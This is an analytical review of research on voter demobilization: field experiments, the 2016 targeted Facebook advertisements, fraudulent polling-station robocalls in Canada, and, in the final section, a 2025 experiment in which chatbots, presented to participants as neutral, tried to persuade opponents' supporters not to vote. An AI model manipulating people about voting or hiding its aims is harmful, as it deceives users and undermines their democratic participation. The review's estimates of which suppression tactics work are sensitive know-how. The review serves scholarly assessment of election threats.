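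The evidence for warnings is equally thin. Students who received the warning and then the false email voted at 11.6%, the same rate as the control group, but the difference from the group without a warning is again five voters. Barton also mentions a case in Kentucky, where a party mistakenly gave its own supporters the wrong polling places. County clerks there send every registered voter a postcard saying when and where to vote, and the postcards helped limit the damage. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it concerns a real election and a defence that officials already use.

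Larger experiments on "prebunking" (giving people accurate information before they meet a false claim) have mostly measured beliefs. Scientific American reports on one with 2,000 American participants, in which prebunking reduced belief in false statements about elections to 12.3%, compared with 19.5% in the control group. The messages worked best when they gave the facts without also warning of conspiracy theories. The false statements were about election security and fraud, so we can't tell from this result whether a similar message would protect someone who hears a false polling date.

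Randomized experiments therefore give no usable estimate of how much procedural deception lowers turnout in a real election. The effect depends on how many people receive the lie, how many of them believe it, and how many believers fail to check it in time. Experiments on phone calls and texts give some idea of how many people an attacker could reach, but they don't measure belief or checking. The lie is quite likely to have a large effect on people who believe it, since they think they have no vote to cast that day, but the effect across everyone targeted could still be very small.

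### Truthful messages that backfired

There is evidence on discouragement from real elections, because a message can put people off voting without containing anything false. In the last four days before the 2008 presidential election, the civic group Voto Latino mailed postcards to young registered Latinos in Colorado who seemed unlikely to vote. One version said that 90% of registered Latinos planned to vote. A second added that only 20% of young Latinos had voted in 2006. *When Reports Depress Rather Than Inspire* (Keane and Nickerson, 2017) found that turnout was 22.5% in a control group that got no postcard and 21.3% among the roughly 7,800 people assigned the second version, a drop of 1.2 percentage points (p = 0.03). The first version had no clear effect, and neither did a third, which added that older Latinos had voted at about twice the rate of young ones.

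Keane and Nickerson think that recipients took the 20% figure as a sign that people like them don't vote. An attacker could easily afford a postcard like this one, which arrived during a hard-fought campaign while both parties were trying to mobilize the same people. But the finding is fragile. If researchers test three postcards that have no effect, they still have about a 9% chance of getting at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower. The drop also came almost entirely from people aged 25 and over, a pattern that Keane and Nickerson had not predicted and found only after looking for differences by sex and by likelihood of voting.

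*Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, by Cao and Athey, also found an unexpected drop in turnout, after people read a message meant to reassure them. In the two weeks before the 2022 midterm election, Cao and Athey recruited about 14,000 registered voters by email for an online survey. Half read that both parties oversee elections, so neither can change the outcome alone, and had a chance to win a $20 gift card if they correctly answered a question about this. The other half read general information about the midterms. The message about oversight raised the share of people who fully trusted the election results by about 5 percentage points. According to official records, 58.5% of the half that read this message voted, compared with 60.0% of the other half. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated the drop at 1.4 percentage points.

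About 12% of the treatment group abandoned the survey, compared with less than 1% of the control group. This is a problem for the trust result because people who quit gave no answers, although Cao and Athey find that the result holds under extreme assumptions about the missing people. The turnout result seems safer because voting records cover people who quit, and the comparison includes almost equal numbers from each group (6,815 and 6,809).

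Nearly all of the drop came from Republicans. Among Republicans who saw the Democrats as a comparatively mild threat, turnout was 59.5% in the treatment group and 66.1% in the control group. Cao and Athey suggest that the message made these voters less hostile to the Democrats and more confident that their own party would win, so they felt less need to vote.

Prebunking is a possible defence, but messages that explain how officials keep elections secure resemble the one that Cao and Athey tested, so they might discourage some people from voting while correcting false beliefs. A plain reminder of the date and polling place seems less likely to discourage voting.

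The true effects of the postcard and the reassuring message are probably smaller than these estimates. Keane and Nickerson's standard error was about 0.5 pp, so a drop had to reach about 1 pp to be statistically significant. The threshold was about 1.4 pp for Cao and Athey. Researchers are more likely to write up an unexpected fall in turnout if it passes the threshold, which inflates the published estimates.

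An experiment in Mexico gives a firmer estimate. A week before municipal elections in 2009, distributors took flyers door to door in randomly chosen precincts across 12 municipalities. In 150 precincts, the flyer showed how much of a public works fund the mayor had spent corruptly, for example through fake receipts. In another 300, a similar flyer gave neutral information about spending. Chong, De La O and colleagues (2015) found in *Does Corruption Information Inspire the Fight or Quash the Hope?* that the corruption flyer lowered turnout by 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.32. Turnout with the neutral flyers was 52%, so about one in 40 people who would otherwise have voted stayed home.

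An attacker would have gained nothing from this drop in turnout. As a share of registered voters, the mayors' parties lost 0.43 percentage points and the challengers together lost 0.86. Each side lost a similar fraction of its support, even though the flyer might have been expected to help the challengers. Many residents already thought their local government was dishonest, and Chong and colleagues suggest that news of corruption can convince people that no politician will do better. That kind of discouragement keeps both sides' supporters at home. To change the result, an attacker would have to send the flyer mainly to the other side's supporters.

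Chong and colleagues also report much larger effects, which deserve caution. Turnout fell by 7 pp where the flyer said that the mayor had misspent more than two-thirds of the money, but only two of the 12 municipalities were in that category. The effect also did not grow steadily with corruption, since turnout fell by 1.8 pp where corruption was low and by 0.3 pp where it was moderate. The article gives a drop of 12 pp for a municipality where 54% of the money was misspent, but this appears to be a calculation error, because the article's own equation gives a drop of less than 1 pp. Mexican law had also barred the parties from campaigning by the week when the flyers went out, so nobody could campaign against the flyers' message.

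A result from Bangladesh looks even more relevant, but its data are in dispute. Ahmed, Hodler and Islam (2023), in *Partisan effects of information campaigns in competitive authoritarian elections*, reported that nonpartisan appeals to vote raised turnout in government strongholds in 2018 and lowered it in opposition strongholds. Researchers who re-examined the study for the Institute for Replication wrote in their *Report on "Partisan effects of information campaigns in competitive authoritarian elections"* that they have "serious concerns about the integrity of the data and the study design". The original researchers replied in *Responses to Bensch, Rose, Neubauer, Ankel-Peters, and Brodeur* that the critics had reproduced all the original results, and that changes to the sampling plan are common in large field experiments. Retraction Watch's *Replication probe finds ‘statistically improbable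 data’ tied to institute in Bangladesh* (2025) describes a wider investigation of the organisation that Islam founded and that collected the data, and the retraction of another paper based on its work. Until the dispute is resolved, the Bangladesh result should carry no weight.

### Attack advertising

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether negative advertising keeps people from voting. It might make a candidate's supporters unwilling to vote for that candidate, or put people off politics altogether.

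The largest experiment on the question is the eight-month advertising campaign that Simon and Altay cite. Acronym, a left-leaning group, spent $8.9 million on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden before the 2020 election, aimed at persuadable voters in five battleground states. It withheld the ads from a randomly chosen control group. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, compared voting records for 2 million people. People in the treatment group had received an average of 754 ad impressions. The average effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12.

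The average combines two slightly different effects. Turnout rose by 0.4 pp among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 pp among those it rated as leaning towards Trump. The gap of 0.7 pp is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the fall among Trump leaners is not, because its standard error is also 0.3 pp. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on vote choice, so they could not tell whether the advertisements turned some Trump leaners against Trump or only made them less enthusiastic.

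Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, reproduced these figures from the original data. They also tried a machine-learning method called a causal forest, which gave larger and statistically significant effects on average and for most groups. They attribute the difference to the method and do not think it undermines the original findings.

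Even if the 0.3 percentage point drop is real, it was expensive. Aggarwal and colleagues give a cost of $4.46 per targeted voter, which works out at about $1,500 for each Trump leaner the advertisements kept from voting. Kling and Stratmann's robocalls added votes for about $9 each. Acronym wanted to change minds, and advertisements written to discourage voting might have lowered turnout more. But Acronym spent $8.9 million and delivered 754 impressions per person, far more than most covert campaigns could manage.

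Earlier estimates were much more alarming. In the 1990s, Stephen Ansolabehere, Shanto Iyengar and their colleagues combined laboratory experiments with data on Senate races and estimated that negative campaigning reduced turnout by 5%. Others soon disputed this. Wattenberg and Brians, in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, found that Americans who remembered negative presidential ads were more likely to vote than those who didn't, although people who follow politics closely are probably more likely both to remember the ads and to vote.

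*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) collected 57 tests of whether negative campaigning lowers turnout and found an average effect of about zero. In the 21 tests that asked people whether they intended to vote, negative campaigning slightly lowered intentions, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. In the 36 that measured actual turnout, it slightly raised turnout. People's stated intentions may therefore be a poor guide to whether a discouraging message works. The paper also found that negative campaigns consistently lowered trust in government and people's sense that they could influence politics. Turnout didn't fall with trust in those studies, and it fell as trust rose in Cao and Athey's, so a message that damages trust in elections won't necessarily keep people from voting.

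Most studies of actual turnout compared campaigns that differed in many ways besides tone. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2005), in *Two Field Experiments Testing Negative Campaign Tactics*, avoided this problem by giving real campaigners two scripts in 2004 and randomly choosing which one each voter heard. In Minnesota, callers to 6,206 undecided young voters either praised the Democrats' policies or criticised the Bush administration's. In Los Angeles, canvassers working from a list of 63,354 people made positive or negative arguments for two ballot measures. Turnout did not differ detectably between the scripts in either place. All the scripts kept to policy, so nastier personal attacks might have a different effect. Mann, Arceneaux and Nickerson later compared positive and negative descriptions of policy proposals and again found little or no difference in real participation, contrary to what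 laboratory experiments had led them to expect.

### Appeals that fail, and threats that backfire

An obvious way to discourage people from voting is to tell them the result is already decided. Alan Gerber and co-workers tested the effect of closeness directly in field experiments published in 2020, by showing people different polls of the same race. They found no effect on turnout, which agrees with the New Haven result and with the near-zero value of p in the model. Cornwall and Kessler note that many studies have found higher turnout in closer races. But close races also attract more advertising, canvassing and news coverage, any of which could raise turnout.

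Reminding people that others can see how they vote may discourage some of them from voting. Barton describes an experiment by Christian Grose and Carrie Russell before the 2008 Iowa Democratic caucuses, where participants declare their choice in public. Reminding people of this cancelled the turnout gain from an appeal to take part. Cancelling a gain is easier than pushing turnout below its normal level.

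Threatening people's right to vote can raise their turnout. In 2012 Florida officials drew up a list of registered voters they suspected of not being citizens, then abandoned the plan to remove them. Daniel Biggers and Daniel Smith found that people on the list were more likely to vote than similar voters who were not on it. The officials had not chosen the names at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. Advocacy groups and news coverage may also have helped mobilize the people on the list. Still, an attacker who uses intimidation risks provoking the same response, especially if the target finds out who is behind it. False information about the election date is less likely to provoke it as long as people believe the information.

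The table lists the estimates from the experiments that lowered turnout or might have. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Experiment | Message | Change in turnout (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton (mock election) | False notice that the election was off | −5.3 | −13.3 to 2.8 |
| Keane and Nickerson | Postcard reporting low turnout among young Latinos | −1.2 | −2.2 to −0.2 |
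| Cao and Athey | Reassurance that both parties oversee elections | −1.4 | −2.8 to 0.0 |
| Chong and colleagues | Flyer on the mayor's corruption | −1.3 | −1.9 to −0.7 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, all voters | Eight months of anti-Trump and pro-Biden advertisements | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.17 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, Trump leaners | The same advertisements | −0.3 | −0.9 to 0.3 |

Discouragement can therefore lower turnout in a real election, and where it has done so the drop was a little over 1 pp. That is more than ordinary mail adds in a high-salience election, but discouragement may still be weaker than encouragement, because the first figure comes from a few surprising results and the second is an average of many mobilization experiments, including the failures. Attack messages, the only discouraging messages that researchers have tested many times, have an average effect close to zero.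 A typical discouraging message probably lowers turnout by less than 1 pp, and only part of that drop helps the attacker unless the message goes mainly to the other side's supporters. However, none of the messages used in real elections came from someone trying to keep people at home, so a deliberate and well-tested campaign could have a larger effect.

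## What do real suppression campaigns show?

The experiments that lowered turnout mostly did so by accident, so researchers have to study real campaigns to learn what a deliberate attempt can do. Two such studies report drops in turnout of about 2 percentage points for Facebook advertisements in the 2016 US presidential election and about 3 points for fraudulent phone calls in Canada's 2011 federal election. Both drops are larger than those in the randomized experiments, which were a little over 1 point.

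In both cases the attackers chose whom to contact. Anyone who wants to keep voters at home has good reason to target people who are already wavering, and those people would vote less than others even if the messages had no effect. This is confounding, in which some other factor affects both who gets a message and who votes. Confounding can also hide a real effect, for instance if an attacker concentrates on close races, where turnout tends to be high.

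### Facebook advertisements in 2016

Young Mie Kim, who said that suppressing turnout is easy compared with persuasion, led the most direct test of that claim, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). About 13,500 members of a commercial survey panel installed a tool that worked like an ad blocker but copied the advertisements each person received instead of blocking them. The tool ran for the six weeks before election day, and 10,441 of the participants also completed a survey about their background and political views.

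The researchers then searched the Facebook advertisements for phrases typical of known Russian suppression messages, and had people check the results. They classified 59,771 advertisements as voter suppression, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaign activity to federal regulators. The four types were calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. Barncard reports in *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* that boycott appeals were the most common.

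This definition of suppression is broad. A Democrat who switches to the Green Party because of an advertisement still votes, so promoting a third party is persuasion. Attacks on a candidate are a normal part of campaigning, and in randomized tests their average effect on turnout was close to zero. The main estimate combines all four types, so it can't show whether the boycott appeals and the deception kept anyone from voting.

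The evidence about who received the advertisements is stronger, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how they affected turnout. In battleground states, non-White people in counties where minorities were the majority received four times as many advertisements as their White neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as White people in mostly White counties outside the battleground states.

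To find out who voted, a data firm matched participants to state voter files. A match could confirm that a person had voted, but a missing record could mean that the person stayed home or that the matching had failed. Kim and colleagues filled these gaps with a machine-learning method that starts from the confirmed voters and estimates who else probably voted.

Kim and colleagues then used entropy balancing to make the people who had seen suppression advertisements comparable with those who had not. For example, if 60% of the exposed people are Democrats, compared with 40% of the unexposed, the method counts each unexposed Democrat as 1.5 people and every other unexposed person as two-thirds of a person, so that Democrats make up 60% of both groups. It does this for many characteristics at once while keeping the weights as even as possible. They balanced 35 characteristics, including race,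 income, education, party, candidate preference and past voting.

After weighting, estimated turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.75% among those who had not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points (p = 0.006). When Kim and colleagues compared only pairs of people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, the difference was 5.7 points. They rely on the weighted estimate because few people have an exact match on that many characteristics, so the larger figure comes from a small and probably unusual part of the sample.

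### How well does the Facebook estimate hold up?

Kim and colleagues tested their result in several ways. A 2016 advertisement can't have affected turnout in 2012, so a gap in 2012 turnout would suggest that the two groups already differed. The result passed this test and a second placebo test. Other matching methods gave similar answers, and a sensitivity analysis suggested that a plausible unmeasured factor was unlikely to explain the result. The 2012 test provides limited reassurance, however, because the weighting had already made the groups similar in voting history.

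The results were weaker when the researchers split the comparison group. People who saw suppression advertisements voted less than people who saw only other political advertisements, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their turnout also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political advertisements. Splitting the comparison group makes each estimate less precise, so a real effect could have been harder to detect. But people who saw other political advertisements are probably the fairest comparison, since political advertisers were targeting both groups.

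Targeting may explain the gap. If a sponsor is good at finding disaffected people, the people who see its advertisements will vote less even if the advertisements have no effect. Kim and colleagues argue that self-selection can't explain the gap, because people see an advertisement only if the sponsor targets them. However, the Internet Research Agency aimed one boycott advertisement at Facebook users with interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." and "African American history", and people's interests on Facebook partly reflect what they do there. Weighting can remove bias from targeting only for characteristics that the researchers measured, so it would miss, for example, people who lost interest in the election after they took the survey.

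The estimates that fill gaps in the voting records are also a problem. A person counted as matched only if their details agreed exactly with the voter file, which is less likely for people who have moved recently. If the people who received suppression advertisements moved more often than others, some who voted could look like non-voters. The sample's overall turnout was close to the national figure, but that doesn't show that the method identified the right individuals as voters.

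The missing records also seem to have made the result look more certain than it is. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for a comparison of 8,548 people. If the researchers had known whether each person voted, the standard error would have been at least about 1.0 points, even with two groups of equal size. They probably used estimated probabilities of voting for many people, which vary less than a plain yes or no, and treated them as observed turnout. With a standard error of 1.0 points, a difference of 1.86 points would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

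The estimate is also large compared with randomized studies of online advertising. The eight-month campaign that Aggarwal and colleagues studied had almost no effect on average turnout. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, including Kim, removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election (*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*). The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political advertisements in that time. The advertisements changed self-reported turnout by no more than 0.7 points.

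An effect is harder to rule out using the official records. Allcott and colleagues estimate from them that seeing the advertisements lowered turnout by 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 3.2 to a rise of 1.3, which includes the 1.86-point drop. (The article labels these figures as percentage points but prints them as fractions, such as −0.009.) Most of the advertisements were meant to raise money or win support, so the experiment can't rule out an effect from boycott appeals shown to a chosen minority. But it found no statistically significant difference between Black or Hispanic users and everyone else in how political advertising affected turnout.

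The 2026 study is good evidence that sponsors aimed suppression advertisements at non-White voters, but weak evidence that the advertisements lowered turnout. The data seem compatible with both no effect and an effect of 1 point. Kim and colleagues write that the effect is small and that causal inference "requires caution", but Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that the study was a "smoking gun" that "ends the discussion". No critique of the study appears to have been published since it came out in January.

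### The 14.2% and 4.7 million figures

Press coverage focused mostly on two larger numbers. One is a 14.2-percentage-point turnout gap for the people the advertisements targeted most heavily. The gap is between non-White people in minority counties of battleground states who saw the advertisements and White people in mostly White counties elsewhere who did not. These groups differ in much besides the advertisements. Kim and colleagues note that White turnout in 2016 was about 12 points higher than non-White turnout, so much of the gap could have existed without any suppression campaign.

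Kim and colleagues also compared people within the targeted group, and found that those who saw the advertisements were 17.3 points less likely to vote than those who did not. This comparison is more relevant, but the figure is hard to believe because it is more than twice the effect of the Michigan letter that threatened to show people's voting records to their neighbors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for some subgroups are imprecise, and hidden differences between the people who saw the advertisements and those who didn't could also inflate these estimates.

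The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (2026), a brief for journalists, describes a 1.9% drop in turnout "across the population", equivalent to 4.7 million fewer votes. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026) repeated the 4.7 million figure and compared it with Hillary Clinton's lead in the national popular vote, which it gave as 4.9 million.

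The 4.7 million figure is 1.9% of all American adults, whom the Census Bureau numbered at 244.8 million in 2016 (cited in Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*). The calculation therefore assumes that every adult saw the advertisements, including people who never used Facebook and non-citizens who couldn't vote. But the 1.86-point estimate is the difference between people who saw the advertisements and people who didn't, so it should apply only to those who saw them. The 4.9 million figure has the same fault, because it is 2% of all adults. Both figures are larger than Clinton's lead of about 2.9 million votes.

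A better calculation multiplies the effect by the number of people exposed. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that networks of fake or misleading accounts reached at least 37 million American Facebook users in 2020. If suppression advertisements had reached as many people in 2016 and lowered their turnout by the full 1.86 percentage points, about 690,000 votes would have been lost. That would still matter in a close election, but it is about a seventh of the published figure and assumes that the advertisements caused the whole difference in turnout.

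### Russian accounts on Twitter

Eady and colleagues studied the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to them and voting. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts. Self-described strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

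One outcome was whether people who preferred Clinton or Trump in April later voted for the other candidate, chose a third party or didn't vote. People exposed to Russian posts were no more likely to change in a way that helped Trump. Eady and colleagues stress that they can't confidently call their estimates causal, because exposure to the posts wasn't random. The sample was also small, and this outcome combined not voting with switching candidates, so a small effect on turnout alone could have gone unnoticed.

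The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Kim and colleagues measured paid advertisements aimed mainly at non-White voters, whereas most of the Twitter posts reached Republicans, whom an attacker helping Trump would not want to keep at home. The Twitter results are more useful as a warning against relying on total reach. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen a Russian post, but we can infer little from that total about how many of the intended targets an attacker reached, or how often.

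### False polling-station calls in Canada

The Canadian case comes closer to pure procedural deception. Before the May 2011 federal election, voters received automated calls falsely saying that their polling station had moved, and some of these calls claimed to come from the national election agency. Canadians can vote only at their assigned station, so anyone who believed the call could waste a trip. Other calls were harassing and pretended to come from a candidate. Many recipients had reportedly told earlier callers that they would not support the Conservatives.

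Cornwall and Kessler estimated the effect on turnout from official results. Complaints had come from 27 of the 308 electoral districts by 26 February 2012, soon after the story broke. These districts had closer races than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Once previous results were taken into account, turnout in the affected districts was about 1 percentage point higher than elsewhere.

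Their solution was to compare polling stations within each district, of which there were more than 200 on average. If the calls went mainly to opponents of the Conservatives, turnout should have fallen most at stations where the opposition had done well in 2008. Turnout did fall more at such stations across the country, perhaps because the opposition parties were worse at mobilizing their supporters. Cornwall and Kessler therefore tested whether the pattern was stronger in the 27 districts. In simplified form, their equation for turnout at a station is

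turnout in 2011 = district average + a × turnout in 2008 + b × opposition share + c × opposition share (affected districts only)

The estimate of c is −0.051. This means that a station where everyone had voted for the opposition would lose 5.1 points more turnout than one where everyone had voted Conservative, after subtracting the gap found in other districts. The opposition's average share in the affected districts was 60%, which gives a drop of about 3 points, or roughly 2,500 votes in the average affected district of 83,268 registered voters. The lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is 1,032 lost votes. In six of the 27 districts, the winner led by fewer than 2,500 votes.

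This calculation assumes that turnout at a wholly Conservative station would have been the same without the calls. The method compares stations only with others in the same district, so a successful Conservative drive to mobilize supporters could produce the same pattern even if the calls kept nobody home. Cornwall and Kessler found that adjusting for Conservative campaign spending made no difference, but they acknowledge they can't rule out other differences in campaigning.

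They also repeated the analysis with longer lists of districts, which grew as more voters came forward, and with the 2008 election, which took place before the calls. The table shows each result as a change in turnout, assuming an opposition share of 60%.

| Districts counted as affected | Election studied | Change in turnout (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (list of 26 February) | 2011 | −3.1 | −4.9 to −1.2 |
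| 57 (list of 29 February) | 2011 | −0.5 | −1.9 to 0.9 |
| 77 (list of 10 March) | 2011 | −0.4 | −2.0 to 1.2 |
| 27 (list of 26 February) | 2008 | −3.7 | −7.7 to 0.3 |

The estimated drop in turnout nearly disappears with the longer lists. Cornwall and Kessler trust the early list more because it apparently came from a leak inside the election agency, while publicity may have prompted mistaken reports later. Such mistakes could explain the change. If the 50 districts added by March had received no calls, including them would reduce a true drop of 3.1 points to about 1.1, well within the interval for the March list. But the finding then depends entirely on the early list being accurate.

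The original list of 27 affected districts may have been incomplete. In May 2013 Canada's Federal Court ruled on challenges to the results in six districts and found that fraud had taken place. Only one of the six, Winnipeg South Centre, was on that list, so the main analysis counted the other five as unaffected.

A more serious problem is that the same districts showed a pattern of about the same size in 2008, before the alleged calls, although it was not quite statistically significant. Cornwall and Kessler suggest that whoever organised the calls may have chosen places based on their 2008 turnout. They also found that polling stations where turnout fell in one election tended to recover in the next, so an old trend should not have continued into 2011. These replies are reasonable, but because the method shows an apparent effect before the calls were made, it provides weak evidence for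 a 3-point drop.

Other evidence does little to settle the matter. *Misinformation and elections*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, reports that 4% of Canadians polled firmly believed they had received a misleading call about where to vote, but that the election agency had only 800 formal complaints from people who said they personally got one. Losing 2,500 votes in each of 27 districts would mean 67,500 missing voters. The small number of complaints doesn't rule out a loss that large, because people who were deceived might never have realised it or complained.

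The court let all six results stand. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote*, the calls had not stopped the eight people who brought the case from voting, and the court found no proof that the calls had stopped anyone else. Overturning a result required proof that the fraud had kept particular people from voting. A campaign could deprive a party of many votes without leaving such proof, so the ruling does not show that the calls had no effect.

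### When polling places really move

When election officials move polling places, the effect on turnout gives a rough idea of how easily confusion about where to vote keeps people at home. Los Angeles County cut its polling places from about 5,000 to 2,000 for California's 2003 recall election, according to Binghamton University. Brady and McNulty (2011), in *Turning Out to Vote*, found that voting at polling places fell by 3.03 percentage points while absentee voting rose by 1.18 points, for a net drop in turnout of 1.85 points.

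Later studies found smaller effects. The ifo Institute's *Polling Place Reassignments Reduce Voter Turnout by 0.4 Percentage Points* summarises research on eight elections in Munich between 2013 and 2020, when officials assigned 58% of home addresses to a new polling station at least once. The changes had no measurable effect on election results. Alipour and Lindlacher (2024), in *How Well-Intentioned Measures Have Unintended Consequences for Election Turnout*, attribute the lost votes to inattentive people who missed the deadline to request a postal ballot. The change of station affected turnout more than the extra distance did.

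*Polling place changes and political participation* (Clinton, Eubank and colleagues, 2021) followed more than 2 million eligible voters in North Carolina across three presidential elections. When officials moved a polling place, fewer of the affected voters voted on election day, but a rise in early voting almost completely made up for the drop.

These results make a 3-point drop in Canada look high. Actually moving a polling place affects everyone assigned to it, but the calls could have reached only some of a district's registered voters. If they reached a quarter, turnout among those people would have had to fall by 12 points to lower overall turnout by 3 points. That 12-point fall would be more than six times the net effect in Los Angeles.

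A false message on election day that a polling place has moved could affect the people who believe it several times as much as a real move would. After a real move, voters can find the correct address in official notices, and many can vote early or by post instead. By election day, it is too late to request a postal ballot.

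## What happens when an AI tries to change votes or turnout?

None of the campaigns described so far used conversational AI, but several research teams have run randomized experiments in which chatbots talk to voters about an election. The most direct test of AI demobilization is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues instructed chatbots to persuade some people not to vote.

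### The US experiment

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans through two online survey platforms. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they preferred Donald Trump to Kamala Harris, and estimated how likely they were to vote. Each person then wrote about the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for either Harris or Trump. The conversation took about eight minutes, and afterwards participants answered the main questions again.

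The chatbot's second goal was to make its candidate's supporters more likely to vote and the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote. The researchers gave the chatbot some general arguments for abstaining and told it to stay polite and factual, so the experiment tested discouragement rather than deception about voting procedures. They told participants that the AI was neutral and explained its real goals only afterwards.

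The conversations changed people's preferences a little. Participants who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 3.7. This gap combines the effects of two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so each moved people by about half as much on average. Participants also said whom they would vote for if the election were that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points.

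The chatbots also made their own candidate's supporters more likely to say they would vote. Voting likelihood rose by 2.64 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.37 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one. But trying to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no visible effect. Those supporters' average voting likelihood rose by 0.41 points in one group and 0.23 in the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

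The result goes against the claim that turnout is easier to move than vote choice. Lin and colleagues found that persuasion worked mostly on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The chatbot also tried to keep those opponents from voting, but in these conversations it was better at softening their preferences than at weakening their intention to vote.

### Could the experiment have missed an effect?

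The figures for opponents compare people's answers before and after the conversation, and the experiment had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot. Eight minutes of thinking about an election might make anyone report a slightly higher likelihood of voting. If a neutral conversation would have raised it by 1 point, an increase of 0.3 would mean the discouragement lowered it by 0.7. A neutral conversation could also have lowered the average, since people who start at 100 can only stay there or fall.

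Random assignment allows a comparison between people who supported the same candidate but talked to opposite chatbots. Trump supporters whom the pro-Trump chatbot encouraged ended up 2.2 points above those whom the pro-Harris chatbot discouraged. The gap among Harris supporters was 2.1 points. These gaps combine the effects of encouragement and discouragement, which cannot be separated without a neutral group.

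Experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland offer a rough check on whether discouragement worked in the United States. The chatbots again encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote, but the researchers told them not to try to change opponents' turnout. If discouragement had worked, the gap should be larger in the United States than in the other two countries. The figures for Canada and Poland come from the standard version of the chatbot.

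| Election | Participants | Opposing chatbot's instruction on turnout | Gap in voting likelihood (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump supporters | Lower it | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| United States | Harris supporters | Lower it | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.1 |
| Canada | Carney supporters | Leave it unchanged | 0.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Canada | Poilievre supporters | Leave it unchanged | 1.6 | −0.9 to 4.0 |
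| Poland | Trzaskowski supporters | Leave it unchanged | 4.4 | 1.0 to 7.8 |
| Poland | Nawrocki supporters | Leave it unchanged | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.0 |

The average gap, weighted by the precision of the estimates, is about 2.2 points in the United States and 1.1 in the other two countries. The difference of 1 point is consistent with a small effect of discouragement, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 2.6. The elections also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that discouragement worked.

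More than half of the American participants put their voting likelihood at 100 before the conversation, which limits how far encouragement could raise the average. Lin and colleagues found much larger gaps among people who started below 100, of 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. A high starting point doesn't limit how far discouragement could lower the average, yet after talking to the opposing chatbot, Trump supporters still put their chance of voting at 85 on average, and Harris supporters at 88.

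The only hint that discouragement had any effect comes from people who started at 100. Among Trump supporters, those who talked to the friendly chatbot ended up 0.8 points higher than those who talked to the opposing one. Among Harris supporters, the difference was 0.5 points. Nobody can rise above 100, so people who talked to the opposing chatbot must have fallen by at least that much on average. Part of the fall is probably noise, because Carney supporters in Canada who started at 100 fell by 1.2 points even after a conversation that encouraged them to vote. A drop from 100 to 99 is also weak evidence that a person will stay home.

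If opponents who started at 100 went down while the average for all opponents went up slightly, then those who started below 100 must have gone up on average. A demobilization campaign would most want to reach these less certain voters, and they should have been the easiest to discourage, but on average they did not become less likely to vote. Their rise doesn't necessarily mean the discouragement backfired, since people who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time.

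### A weak attempt at discouragement

The chatbots may have been bad at discouraging people from voting. It is confusing to be told both that a candidate deserves your support and that voting isn't worth the trouble. A referee raised this problem before publication. In their replies, which *Nature* published under the paper's working title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues agree that combining the two messages may have been counterproductive. They had expected the combination to be the most effective way of shifting votes, and they dropped it for Canada and Poland.

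A sample conversation in the paper's supplement illustrates the problem. The chatbot tells a voter that it will make the case for Trump and also explain why one vote might not affect the outcome. The rest of the excerpt is about Trump's judicial appointments and never returns to whether one vote matters. A chatbot used only to discourage voting would have spent all three rounds of the conversation on that point.

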